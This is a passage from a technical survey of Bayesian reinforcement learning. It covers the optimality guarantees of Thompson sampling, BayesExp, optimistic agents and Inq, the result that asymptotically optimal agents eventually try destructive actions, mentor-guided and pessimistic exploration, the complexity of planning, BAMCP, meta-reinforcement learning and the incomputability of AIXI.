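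Leike explains why the method works in general. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards are lower and the environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little may keep its weight while the agent follows its policy, since the true environment can look the same under that policy. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose policies do well in the true one, and the rewards are then higher than the pessimistic environment predicted, so it loses weight too. This argument is easy to make precise when all environments are deterministic. In random environments a low reward may be due to chance, so Leike's proof uses statistical distances between predictions instead.

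Expected loss can tend to zero even if the agent makes serious mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less probable. In Leike's example, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and from some unknown time onwards, taking the other action twice in a row might lead to a reward of 1. If it never does, a Thompson sampling agent still draws an environment with the hidden reward infinitely often, and then commits to both steps of the test. After the first step, going back at once would be worth γ/2, but the agent's plan is worth at most γ²/2. With γ = 0.9 the loss is at least 0.045, and it recurs forever, so Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike leaves open whether it is weakly optimal, although Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe it as weakly optimal.

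Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose one bandit arm always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the other 99 give 0. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses a total of 1 compared with always pulling the best arm. A Thompson sampling agent that redraws at every step searches for the best arm and loses about 50.

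### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp separates exploring from earning reward. It defines expected information gain as the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's posterior. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when one environment has all the weight and one bit when two environments share it equally. At each step, the agent calculates the largest information gain it can expect within an effective horizon. If this is above a threshold, which falls slowly to zero over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy.

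An agent that sought unpredictable percepts would be distracted by noise. A fair coin stays unpredictable forever, but an agent that knows the coin is fair learns nothing from tossing it.

BayesExp needs a prior with finite entropy, and that entropy limits how much the agent can explore. Suppose the entropy starts at 100 bits and the threshold has not yet fallen below 0.1 bits. The agent has then started at most 1,000 rounds of exploration, averaged over the prior. If each round lasts 22 steps, exploration has taken at most 22,000 steps on average, which is a negligible share of a long enough run. In general, the limit is proportional to the horizon divided by the threshold. The theorem requires this ratio to grow more slowly than the agent's age, so that the share of time spent exploring tends to zero.

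BayesExp eventually predicts the consequences of all policies, whereas Thompson sampling tests only policies that are optimal in some environment. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, consider phases of pure exploration irrational. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the first cannot be better, yet an agent exploring only to reduce its uncertainty may still choose it. They would allow the agent to try a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85, because it might be the best.

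### Optimistic agents

Sunehag and Hutter's agent keeps a finite list of candidate environments. It picks the candidate and policy that together give the highest value, then follows that policy. It deletes any candidate that a percept contradicts, and chooses again if it deletes the one it was using.

The proof is short when the candidates are deterministic. If no later percept contradicts the candidate the agent is using, the agent receives exactly the rewards that candidate predicts. The true environment is also a candidate, so the chosen candidate predicts at least as much reward as any policy could earn in the true environment. The agent's policy is therefore optimal in the true environment, even if the chosen candidate is false. With n candidates there can be at most n − 1 contradictions, after which the agent makes no more errors.

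The agent can fall short by more than a given tolerance only in the last effective horizon before a contradiction. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 per cent of the maximum value, Sunehag and Hutter's bound is about 46 bad steps per contradiction, or 414 with ten candidates. The bound grows in proportion to the number of candidates, which makes it useless for large classes. Sunehag and Hutter improve it for environments built from separate "laws", each predicting part of what happens. If 20 features can each follow one of two laws, the 40 laws generate about a million environments, but the improved bound is proportional to 40. For countable classes, the agent adds candidates gradually, and the number of errors depends on how fast.

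A Bayes-optimal agent has a similar guarantee if its mixture ξ is optimistic, meaning that V*_ξ is at least V*_μ from some step onwards. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value becomes accurate, so it earns close to V*_ξ, which is at least V*_μ. The condition fails when the agent wrongly abandons the 0.9 arm, because V*_ξ is then only about 0.5. To make the condition easier to satisfy, Sunehag and Hutter suggest using several mixtures, such as AIXI's mixtures for a few different universal machines, and acting on the one with the highest value. Only one of them has to be optimistic at any time, though all must give the true environment positive weight.

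### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 agent is called Inq, short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner". Like BayesExp, it looks for policies with high expected information gain, but it does not commit to following them.

For each length m, Inq finds the most informative plan for the next m steps, which the paper calls an expedition. It takes the first action of this plan with probability

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain}

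where η is a constant. At each of the following m − 1 steps, it takes the plan's next action with the same probability. If it takes none of the exploratory actions on offer, it takes the Bayes-optimal one. The upper limits are 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. To complete a three-step expedition, the agent has to choose it three times in a row, which has a probability of at most 1 in 46,656.

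Cohen and colleagues prove strong optimality as follows:

1. The prior has finite entropy. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a positive level infinitely often, the agent would complete it often enough to gain infinite information, which is impossible. All exploration probabilities therefore tend to zero.
2. An expedition's probability can tend to zero only if its expected information gain does. When even the most informative plan of length m has almost nothing to reveal, the agent's predictions for every plan of that length are accurate.
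3. With a bounded horizon, rewards beyond some fixed number of steps hardly matter. Accurate predictions up to that point are enough to make the Bayes-optimal policy nearly optimal in the true environment.
4. The agent almost always follows the Bayes-optimal policy by then, so its own loss tends to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem ruling out strong optimality does not apply, because it covers only deterministic policies. In their example with γ = 0.9, the agent has to test "down" repeatedly, for three steps in a row each time, and a deterministic agent has a low value at the start of each test.

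Suppose instead that a randomised agent plays down with probability k^(−1/3) at step k. This probability falls from 0.1 at step 1,000 to 0.01 at step 1,000,000, so the expected loss from exploring tends to zero. The expected loss is just as small after the agent has played down twice, because the agent makes a new random choice at each step. The chance of playing down three times in a row is about 1/k, which is high enough to give infinitely many tests with probability 1, as in the earlier bandit. Thompson sampling is also randomised, but it commits to a whole round after each draw, so its loss keeps returning.

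A growing horizon would require longer and longer tests. The proof shows that Inq's predictions become accurate any fixed number of steps ahead, but the number of steps that matter might grow faster than the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Inq is also incomputable in that class. Lattimore and Hutter's argument against computable policies extends to randomised ones, since an environment can calculate the policy's probabilities and reward the less likely action.

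### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

A designer may care less about asymptotic optimality than about regret, the loss counted from the start. Over m steps in μ, the regret of π is

R_m(π, μ) = max_{π′} E_μ^{π′}[r_1 + … + r_m] − E_μ^π[r_1 + … + r_m]

Regret is sublinear if R_m/m tends to zero. No agent can ensure this in both Heaven-and-Hell environments, so Leike adds an assumption. An environment μ is recoverable if

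sup_π | E_μ^{π*}[V*_μ(h_t)] − E_μ^π[V*_μ(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞

where π* is the optimal policy for μ and h_t is the history before step t. In other words, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t, and then switches to the optimal policy, has almost the same value from then on as one that behaved optimally throughout.

Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, any policy whose expected loss tends to zero has sublinear regret. Recoverability ensures that past mistakes hardly reduce the best attainable value, and the vanishing loss means that the agent comes close to that value. To extend the result from discounted values to undiscounted sums of rewards, the theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions.

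Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount. Suppose that after a mistake the agent receives no reward for ten steps, then can earn 1 per step again. With γ = 0.9, the mistake lowers its value from 1 to 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 whenever it happens, so the environment is not recoverable. With Leike's discount γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, those ten steps carry about 5 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000, so the loss of value tends to zero and the environment is recoverable. However, the horizon under this discount grows without bound, and Inq's theorem requires a bounded one, so Leike's result does not give Inq sublinear regret in this example.

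Without recoverability, even an agent that knows μ can have linear regret. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 1/2 at every step and a reward of 1 for three steps followed by nothing. At γ = 0.7, the second option is worth 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66 and the first is worth 1/2, so the agent takes the second. After those three steps, its regret grows by 1/2 per step forever.

Low regret does not imply that the expected loss tends to zero either, because an agent can keep making serious mistakes at fixed steps that become increasingly rare.

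### What exploration can destroy

In the earlier "standing offer", the agent can take a safe reward of 1/2 at every step or go through a door to a permanent heaven or hell. The table shows when each agent goes through the door, for two prior weights on hell. Inq's constant η is 1, and information is measured in bits.

| Agent | Hell has weight 0.6 | Hell has weight 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never | Never |
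| Thompson sampling | With probability 0.4 at each draw | With probability 0.001 at each draw |
| BayesExp | Once its threshold is below 0.97 | Once its threshold is below 0.011 |
| Optimistic agent | At once | At once |
| Inq | With probability at least 0.5 at each step | With probability at least 0.011 at each step |

All four exploring agents eventually go through the door, even if it leads to hell. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a much wider range of environments. Their theorem has three premises:

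1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones.
2. In the true environment, the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. They call this the No Heaven assumption.
3. Some event, such as the agent's destruction, remains accessible. This means that a recognisable situation recurs infinitely often in which a particular computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability.

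Under these premises, the event happens with probability 1. Without the third premise, it either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem also holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the situation must recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every policy infinitely often in the recurring situation. Suppose it stopped trying some policy there after n attempts. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent makes attempt n + 1, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable relative to the true one, so it belongs to the class. The agent would see the same percepts in it and would also stop after n attempts. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal there, because one more attempt would have earned it the maximum reward forever. So the agent must keep trying even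 policies that may destroy it. If each attempt is fatal with probability 0.001, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with probability 0.37 and 10,000 with probability 0.00005.

Cohen and colleagues give the example of one of them wondering, as a child, whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

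The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent could satisfy it and still survive for longer than anyone cares about. It also does not apply to agents that can rule out hidden heavens in advance, for example because their class contains only ergodic MDPs. The No Heaven assumption is less restrictive than it looks. A designer could promise near-maximal reward forever so the agent could stop exploring, but this would amount to freezing its policy. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even where the assumption is false.

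Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program. It also does not suit a factory robot behind a good safety barrier, so this outcome is sometimes harmless.

To limit the danger, Sunehag and Hutter suggest that the agent first rule out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one candidate environment, then choose optimistically among the rest. In the standing offer, the agent would keep the safe reward, and its error bound would apply to the environment without the door. But the rule excludes both actions in Heaven-and-Hell, and it would exclude every action in a class as large as all computable environments, because each action leads to disaster in at least one of them.

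### Exploring with a mentor

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments if someone who knows more chooses its exploratory actions. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper describes such an agent, Mentee. It normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but with some probability it lets a mentor choose the action. This probability rises with the information the agent expects to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy.

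If Mentee's horizon is bounded, the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero, and its value eventually at least matches what the mentor would achieve from the same history. Unlike an agent that only imitates, Mentee may do better than the mentor. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable set that the agent considers possible, and that the agent's prior has finite entropy. The mentor does not have to be nearly optimal, but leaving exploration to it only makes sense if the designer trusts it not to cause the disaster in question.

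Mentee explores safely, but it can still walk into a trap while exploiting. Suppose the door in the standing offer leads to hell, but Mentee gives heaven a weight of 0.6. The Bayes-optimal action is to go through, even if the mentor always refuses to, because Mentee updates its beliefs about the mentor and the environment separately and so does not treat the refusal as evidence about the door. Once in hell, Mentee matches the value the mentor would get from there, which is zero.

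The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 addresses this problem. It considers a set of environments that together have most of the posterior weight, and maximises its expected reward in the worst of them. With both environments in the set, it would refuse to go through the door even if heaven had a weight of 0.6. It also defers to a mentor, with a probability that tends to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter prove, under an assumption about the environment class, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause any kind of event that has not happened before. The mentor has to be safe, because the guarantee does not rule out the kinds of events that the mentor has already caused.

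Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting, MDPs with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The agent's regret stays finite even if the mentor often makes mistakes, as long as the mentor has a positive probability of choosing the best action in every state. The method can't be used in general environments, where the agent may never see the same situation twice.

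Plaut and colleagues (2025) relax this by letting the agent transfer what it learns between similar states. The mentor's advice therefore has to remain useful in states that resemble the one it was given for. Their algorithm's regret and number of questions to the mentor both grow more slowly than the agent's lifetime, even in MDPs with irreversible mistakes.

In other designs, the mentor only vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent. But they doubt that a mentor can always do so. A person may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

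### Gridworld experiments

In a 2017 paper at the AI conference IJCAI, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used the AIXIjs software to compare several of these agents. Cohen and colleagues followed the same conventions when they tested Inq in 2019. Each agent moved around a grid with one hidden dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents planned only six steps ahead and used 600 random samples per decision instead of exact expectimax. Cohen and colleagues averaged 50 simulations per agent, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

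On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly, and both did better than Thompson sampling. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling did worse because its agent often drew an environment whose dispenser was more than six steps away. It then saw no reward within its planning range and moved at random, while the other two agents always had a reason to visit new cells.

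These grids contained no traps. For the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

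The result illustrates the theory but is weak evidence about how the ideal agents would compare. With γ = 0.99, a six-step plan leaves out about 94 per cent of the discount weight. The mentor, unlike the other agents, also had perfect knowledge of the traps. The comparison did not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent. The agents' shared prior gave each unvisited cell a 1/4 probability of being a trap, so a Bayes-optimal agent would have had a strong reason to stay where it was and earn nothing rather than risk the −30.

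## The cost of exact planning in small environment classes

The gridworld agents used random samples because an exact expectimax search quickly becomes too large. With 2 actions and 2 percepts, every step multiplies the number of branches by four, so a lifetime of m steps gives a tree with 4^m leaves. That is about one million at m = 10 and 1.1 × 10^12 at m = 20. A computer that evaluated a billion leaves per second would need 18 minutes for 20 steps and 37 years for 30. The size of the tree depends only on the numbers of actions, percepts and steps, so a small environment class does not reduce it.

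### Merging histories that leave the same belief

Many branches are redundant if the order of events does not matter. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe an agent that must divide twenty flips between two coins of unknown bias to get as many heads as possible. If the agent starts with a separate uniform prior over each coin's probability of heads, its posterior for each coin is a Beta distribution that depends only on how many heads and tails that coin has produced. These four counts are therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain everything in the history that matters for prediction.

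The agent can reach 10,626 belief states within twenty flips, because that is the number of ways to choose four non-negative whole numbers whose sum is at most 20. It can calculate the states' values backwards from the last flip, visiting each state once.

Suppose two flips remain, the first coin has produced one head and one tail, and the second is untried. Both have a 1/2 chance of heads on the next flip. If the agent starts with the first coin, a head raises that coin's chance to 3/5, and after a tail the agent switches to the second coin. The expected number of heads is 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/5 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1.05. If the agent starts with the untried coin, a head raises that coin's chance to 2/3, and the expected number is about 1.08. The untried coin is the better choice because its result changes the agent's beliefs more.

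### Solving one arm at a time

Even if the agent tracks only the counts of heads and tails for each arm, a bandit with many arms has too many belief states for exact planning to be practical. With ten coins as arms and twenty flips, there are about 1.4 × 10^11. Under geometric discounting, however, the agent can analyse each arm separately and give it a single number, its Gittins index. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls the arm with the highest index.

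The index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can achieve by pulling the arm and choosing when to stop:

G = max_τ E[r_1 + γ r_2 + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here τ is the number of pulls before the agent stops, which may depend on the results of those pulls. In the earlier example, an unknown arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, each with probability 1/2. The best stopping rule is to stop after a 0 and otherwise continue forever, which gives an index of 1/(2 − γ). The index exceeds the known arm's 0.6 when γ is above 1/3, the same threshold as before.

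The index usually exceeds the arm's expected reward because it includes the value of learning. Guez and colleagues give the example of an arm with a Beta(17, 19) posterior, the result of 16 successes and 18 failures under a uniform prior. Its expected reward is 0.472, but at γ = 0.95 its index is 0.5044, so the Bayes-optimal agent prefers it to an arm with a known expected reward of 0.5.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the discount weight. One arm has 1,035 belief states over 44 pulls, so calculating ten arms separately involves 10,350 belief states. A joint calculation for all ten would have to cover about 2 × 10^16 belief states.

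The method works because an arm does not change unless the agent pulls it, and results from one arm contain no information about another. The arms in OnlyOne are not independent, because exactly one action gives a reward and a failure of one arm makes the others more likely to give it. The optimality theorem also requires geometric discounting, so it does not apply to the twenty-flip problem.

In a Markov decision process (MDP) with several states, an action can also change which experiments are available next. An agent in one room may want to test a lever in another, but the value of the test depends on how long it takes to get there and whether the agent can return. The agent therefore cannot value each action separately. Duff and Barto propose, without experimental results, an approximation that treats the current state as a bandit. Each pull consists of an action and everything that follows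 until the agent returns to the same state, and the calculation holds the agent's behaviour in the other states fixed.

### Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes

The general construction is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose states combine the visible state with the agent's beliefs. Duff (2002) calls these combined states "hyperstates" in *Optimal learning*. With a Dirichlet prior, the beliefs consist of one count for each combination of state, action and next state, so an MDP with S states and A actions has S²A counts. Each step adds 1 to one of the counts. The table shows how many belief states an agent could reach from a known starting state.

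| Problem | Steps | Histories of full length | Distinct belief states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 10,626 |
| Two coins | 100 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 4,598,126 |
| MDP with 2 states, 2 actions | 20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 498,542 |
| Ten coins | 20 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| MDP with 5 states, 2 actions | 20 | 10^20 | at most 1.6 × 10^17 |

The two-state MDP has a tree of the same size as the two-coin problem but 47 times as many belief states, because the agent must learn about each action in each state.

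Duff writes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, describe exponential growth in the amount of history retained. This is correct if every history is treated as a separate state. If the agent merges histories with equal counts, and the numbers of states (S) and actions (A) are fixed, the growth is only polynomial. But the degree of the polynomial can be as high as S²A, which is 400 for ten states and four actions, so merging histories helps little in practice.

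### What PSPACE-complete means

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description, with no limit on time. Expectimax can stay within such a memory limit by searching the tree one branch at a time. At m = 20 it visits 10^12 leaves but stores intermediate results for only the 20 levels of the current branch.

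A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, but few computer scientists expect to find one.

An agent that knows its MDP and always sees the current state can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is P-complete, so highly parallel computers most likely cannot solve it much faster. They also proved that the finite-horizon problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state.

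A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a known MDP with a visible state, so the polynomial-time algorithms for such MDPs apply to it. But their running time is polynomial in the number of belief states, which can be exponential in the length of the original problem's description.

Restricting the agent to policies with short descriptions makes planning easier, but it is still hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even calculating the expected reward of one small policy under partial observability is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. The expected reward is a sum over exponentially many histories. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a solver for PP.

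A single decision can also be hard to compute if the agent's observations are hard to interpret. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that choosing the Bayes-optimal action from a signal is intractable in general unless one action is best in every state. The choice can be intractable even with few actions, states and signals, because extracting the relevant information from a signal can be a hard computation.

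### When only the true model is hidden

In a finite class of known MDPs, the agent sees the current state, and the only hidden fact is which MDP it is in, which never changes. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, call this a hidden-model MDP. They prove that even with this simpler structure than a general partially observable process, deciding whether some policy has a value above a given threshold is still PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon.

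The problem belongs to PSPACE because it is a special case of planning under partial observability. The proof that it is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE starts from a question-asking problem that Conitzer and Sandholm had already proved PSPACE-hard. In that problem, an agent must identify the true state of the world among n possibilities by asking at most N questions. Each answer narrows the possibilities. If several answers to a question are true, the agent receives one of them at random. The agent then names a state and earns a reward if that state is correct.

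Chadès and colleagues turn each possible state of the world into one candidate MDP. Asking a question becomes an action, the answer becomes the next visible state, and the agent uses its final action to name the MDP it believes is true. A policy for the hidden-model MDP is therefore a plan for which questions to ask. Finding the best plan is hard because the best second question depends on the answer to the first.

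The proof uses more candidates and more visible states as the original problem grows, so it does not show that planning is hard for a fixed small class. If the numbers of states and actions are fixed, the posterior depends only on the transition counts, so the number of belief states the agent plans over again grows polynomially with the horizon.

With two candidates, the posterior is a single number between 0 and 1. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 points for each visible state, and the agent can interpolate values between them. With four candidates the grid has 176,851 points, and with ten, about 4.3 × 10^12. Chadès and colleagues note that conservation managers had relied on such grids, which limited them to very small problems.

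The case study was a threatened population of Gouldian finches in the Kimberley region of Australia. Four experts each supplied a model of how the birds would respond to four management actions, such as controlling feral cats. In a version with two visible states and the four models, a standard exact solver reached a horizon of only five steps in 349 seconds, producing a value function with 3,753 linear pieces. A solver that exploited the visible state took 107 seconds.

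Planning time also depended on the solver, not just the number of models. With 81 visible states and two models, the standard solver took 704 seconds to plan four steps ahead, while the specialised one took 0.59 seconds. *MOMDPs* also reports good results from approximate solvers that calculate values only at beliefs the agent is likely to reach. But *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (2017) reports very slow convergence on all but trivial problems of this kind.

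### Sampling the tree with BAMCP

In 2012 Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP, which estimates the best action from random simulations. Before each real action, the agent repeats these steps until its planning time runs out:

1. Draw one MDP from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a run from the current state, using the drawn MDP to generate each next state. At a point in the tree that earlier simulations have visited, choose the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Here Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the action was chosen there, and c is a constant.
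3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the run with a simpler policy.
4. Update the average return of every action along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average return at the root of the tree. The search concentrates on promising branches, but the square-root term ensures that it keeps returning to actions it has tried less often.

Bayes-optimal planning depends on how beliefs will change, and BAMCP accounts for these changes by sampling, without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. For example, the arm succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.3, each with weight 1/2. Of 1,000 simulations that pull the arm, about 500 use 0.9, of which about 450 succeed, and about 500 use 0.3, of which about 150 succeed. About 600 simulations therefore reach the branch after a success, and about 75 per cent of them use 0.9, which matches the posterior given by Bayes'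 rule.

This works only if the choice of action never depends on which MDP the simulation has drawn. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar justification. Thompson sampling breaks this condition because it follows the best policy for the MDP it has drawn. BAMCP averages over all the MDPs that reach a given point, so it can value an action for the information it provides.

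Guez and colleagues also save time by sampling only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs. This made planning 35 times faster in a 264-state maze.

With enough simulations and a suitable constant c, the estimated value at the root converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value, where ε is the precision at which the simulations stop looking ahead. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this allows an error of up to 0.2 when the total discounted reward is at most 20. The theorem gives no useful bound for a limited number of simulations. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the search can go wrong for a long time if the best policy lies in a part of the tree where rewards are generally low.

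In tests on bandits, where Gittins indices give the exact answer, convergence was slow when the two choices were nearly equal in value. Pulling the Beta(17, 19) arm first is worth 10.088 in total discounted reward and pulling the known arm first is worth 10.0836, so the wrong choice loses only about 0.004.

In four standard tasks, BAMCP earned more reward on average than BFS3, an earlier tree search by Asmuth and Littman; SBOSS, which combines several sampled models optimistically; and Kolter and Ng's bonus method. Guez and colleagues allowed between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds of planning per step and reported results for each method's best parameter setting.

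| Task | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Maze, 264 states | 965.2 | 240.9 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

The scores in the first row are nearly tied, but those in the larger tasks differ substantially. In the maze, the best previously published score was 817.6, for the method by Dearden and colleagues that uses the value of perfect information.

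BAMCP also worked on an infinite grid where each row and column had its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. Applying Bayes' rule there takes a lot of computation because every observation affects beliefs about many cells, and BAMCP reduces this work by updating beliefs only at the root. The agent earned more with the correct prior than with one that swapped the parameters for rows and columns.

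*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adapts the method to continuous states and to goals written as logical formulas, which can require events to happen in a certain order.

### Networks trained over many tasks

BAMCP plans afresh before every action. A neural network can instead do most of the computation during training. In meta-reinforcement learning, the trainer repeatedly draws a task from a distribution, lets the network act in it for many steps, and adjusts the network to increase its total reward. The network needs some form of memory because it receives no label for the current task. After training, its behaviour can change with the history even if its parameters stay fixed.

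If the training distribution gives task ν the probability w_ν, the training objective is Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π, which is the value of π in the mixture. A network that maximised it exactly would be Bayes-optimal, with the training distribution as its prior. The network does not have to store a posterior explicitly, though some designs include an approximate one. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such design, VariBAD, as using variational inference to model uncertainty about the task. *VariBASed* (2026) combines learned approximations of this kind with Monte Carlo planning.

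The clearest tests use problems small enough to have known solutions. On two-armed bandits, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compared trained recurrent networks with the Gittins solution and found that the networks earned close to the Bayes-optimal reward. But their internal states did not match the minimal belief states, so different histories that should lead to the same belief could leave a network in different states. Adding modules trained to make predictions brought the internal states closer to the Bayes-optimal ones. In the hardest version of the Tiger problem, where an agent must infer from unreliable observations which door hides a tiger, only the networks with these modules came close to the optimal reward.

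*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that a transformer trained without an exploration bonus earned more reward than Thompson sampling on three-armed bandits. This result is consistent with approximate Bayes-optimality but does not establish it, because Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal. The transformer also kept exploring when its training objective ignored rewards from later episodes, although information for those episodes had no value under that objective. Its actions were random at first and became more predictable with experience. Exploration by a trained network is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to weigh the value of information.

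Researchers have also trained language models on bandits. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that a bias towards exploitation emerged in such training.

### Which guarantees survive approximation

Suppose an approximate policy π has a value in the mixture within δ of the Bayes-optimal value. Then another policy's weighted gains over π can exceed its weighted losses by at most δ, so π is approximately balanced Pareto optimal. Ordinary Pareto optimality can fail, because another policy may do better than π in one environment ν and equally well in all the others. That policy's advantage in ν is at most δ/w_ν, where w_ν is the weight of ν in the mixture. With δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.002 if ν has weight 0.5, but 1 if ν has weight 0.001, which is no restriction when values lie between 0 and 1.

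The value-difference lemma changes in the same way. If a rival policy loses L_ν in each environment, the loss of π in the true environment μ satisfies

V*_μ − V_μ^π ≤ (1/w_μ) · (δ + Σ_ν w_ν · L_ν)

For average reward, the policy remains self-optimising if the class has a self-optimising policy and the error δ tends to zero as the lifetime grows. If δ stays at 0.001 and the true environment has weight 0.01, the bound allows a permanent loss of 0.1 per step. Discounted guarantees about late behaviour also need the error to be small after the agent's actual history, because late steps carry too little discount weight for a small error at the start to ensure good behaviour later.

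If an agent keeps an exact posterior and evaluates the policy it actually follows, its estimate of that policy's value becomes accurate whatever the policy is, so imperfect planning does not affect this guarantee. The guarantee can fail if the posterior is approximate, because the approximation may give negligible weight to the true environment.

BAMCP makes the planning error small only in the limit of many simulations, and training a network gives no general bound on δ. Researchers can measure the error on bandits against the exact solution, but they usually have no exact solution for larger problems. The average error can also be low when a network fails completely on rare tasks. A network that gets no reward on one task in a thousand and acts optimally on the rest loses at most 0.001 on average.

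These bounds do not apply to a task outside the training distribution, because such a task has zero prior weight. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, including Mastermind and mazes. Success on the new games would have to come from the network's ability to generalise, which the Bayesian theorems do not cover.

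## Computability when every computable environment is possible

For a finite class of known environments, a program could in principle finish exact planning, though it might take too long. AIXI averages over all computable environments, and no program can compute its policy, however long it runs. One obstacle is that a program can only approximate the mixture's probabilities from below. Another is that choosing the best action requires comparing values that are limits of such approximations.

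### Rising lower bounds

A computer can approximate the probability that the mixture ξ gives to a series of percepts by running all candidate programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of length ℓ has produced those percepts. The total never falls and converges to the true probability, which makes ξ "lower semicomputable". But the running total doesn't show how close it is to that probability, because a program that has produced nothing for a billion steps may produce the right percept at the next step or run forever without producing it. No algorithm can decide in general which will happen, because that would solve the halting problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

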